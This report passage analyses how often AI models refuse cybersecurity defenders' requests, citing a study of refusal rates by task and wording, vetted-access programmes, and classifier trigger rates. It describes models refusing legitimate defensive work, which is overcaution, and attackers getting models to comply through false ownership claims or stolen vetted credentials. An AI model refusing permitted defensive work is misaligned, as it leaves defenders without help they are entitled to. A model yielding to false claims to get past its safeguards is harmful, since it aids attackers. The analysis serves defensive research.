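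Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse requests from defenders. All 2,390 prompts came from student teams defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. The overall refusal rate for three models from 2024 was 12.2%, counting evasive and vague answers as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

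The models refused most often on tasks that matter in a real attack.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The zero for log analysis doesn't contradict Hugging Face's experience, because its logs were full of live attack commands and the newer models have different safeguards.

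The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Harder tasks could partly explain these differences, so Campbell and colleagues also rewrote the refused prompts to remove the mention of authorisation. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

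Some of these results come from few prompts. The published rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained the suspicious words, and a similarly small share mentioned authorisation. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both, appears to be five refusals in ten prompts. The study measured refusals by the models themselves, not by separate screening systems, so its percentages can't be used to estimate the false-positive rates of current products.

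The effect of authorisation seems to conflict with the criminals' logs, in which claiming ownership often got the model to comply. The models and settings differed, and an attacker could try again after a refusal, whereas each student prompt counted once. But one would expect both results if models could not reliably check such claims, and some treated them as a reason to help while others treated them as a sign of deception.

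CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that defenders treat a safeguard's reaction as a possible sign of a security flaw. For example, if a model explains most of a program but refuses to discuss one function, that function may deserve a closer look. The refusal is only a hint, because safeguards often react to harmless security work. An attacker with access to the same code could also use it.

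### Vetted access and published figures

AI companies have responded by giving approved defenders more access. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, but with safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic announced at launch that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos 5 first, through Project Glasswing.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards on the general version might flag legitimate work.

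Vetting helps establish who is asking, but a company that applies for access during an attack may get it too late. Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, so a provider still needs to watch vetted accounts for unusual behaviour.

Most users are not in these programmes, and how much a false alarm affects them depends on how the system responds to a flagged request. When the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the user may still get useful help. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

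That figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms and covers topics besides cybersecurity, so it isn't a false-positive rate for malicious code. Most triggers are probably still false alarms, because malicious sessions are rare. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers++ refused, because a session can contain many queries. If each session had 20 queries and triggers were independent across queries, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries.

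According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave the model's cyber classifiers a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. This comparison helps someone choose between the models, but without the actual rates, a security team can't estimate how many of its own requests would fail.

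OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Changing the refusal threshold alone could not have produced both improvements. But the comparison covers the model's responses to many kinds of harmful request, so it doesn't measure the recall of OpenAI's cyber screens.

Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This doesn't rule out less severe failures, such as a model accepting a false claim of ownership and writing one part of a larger attack.
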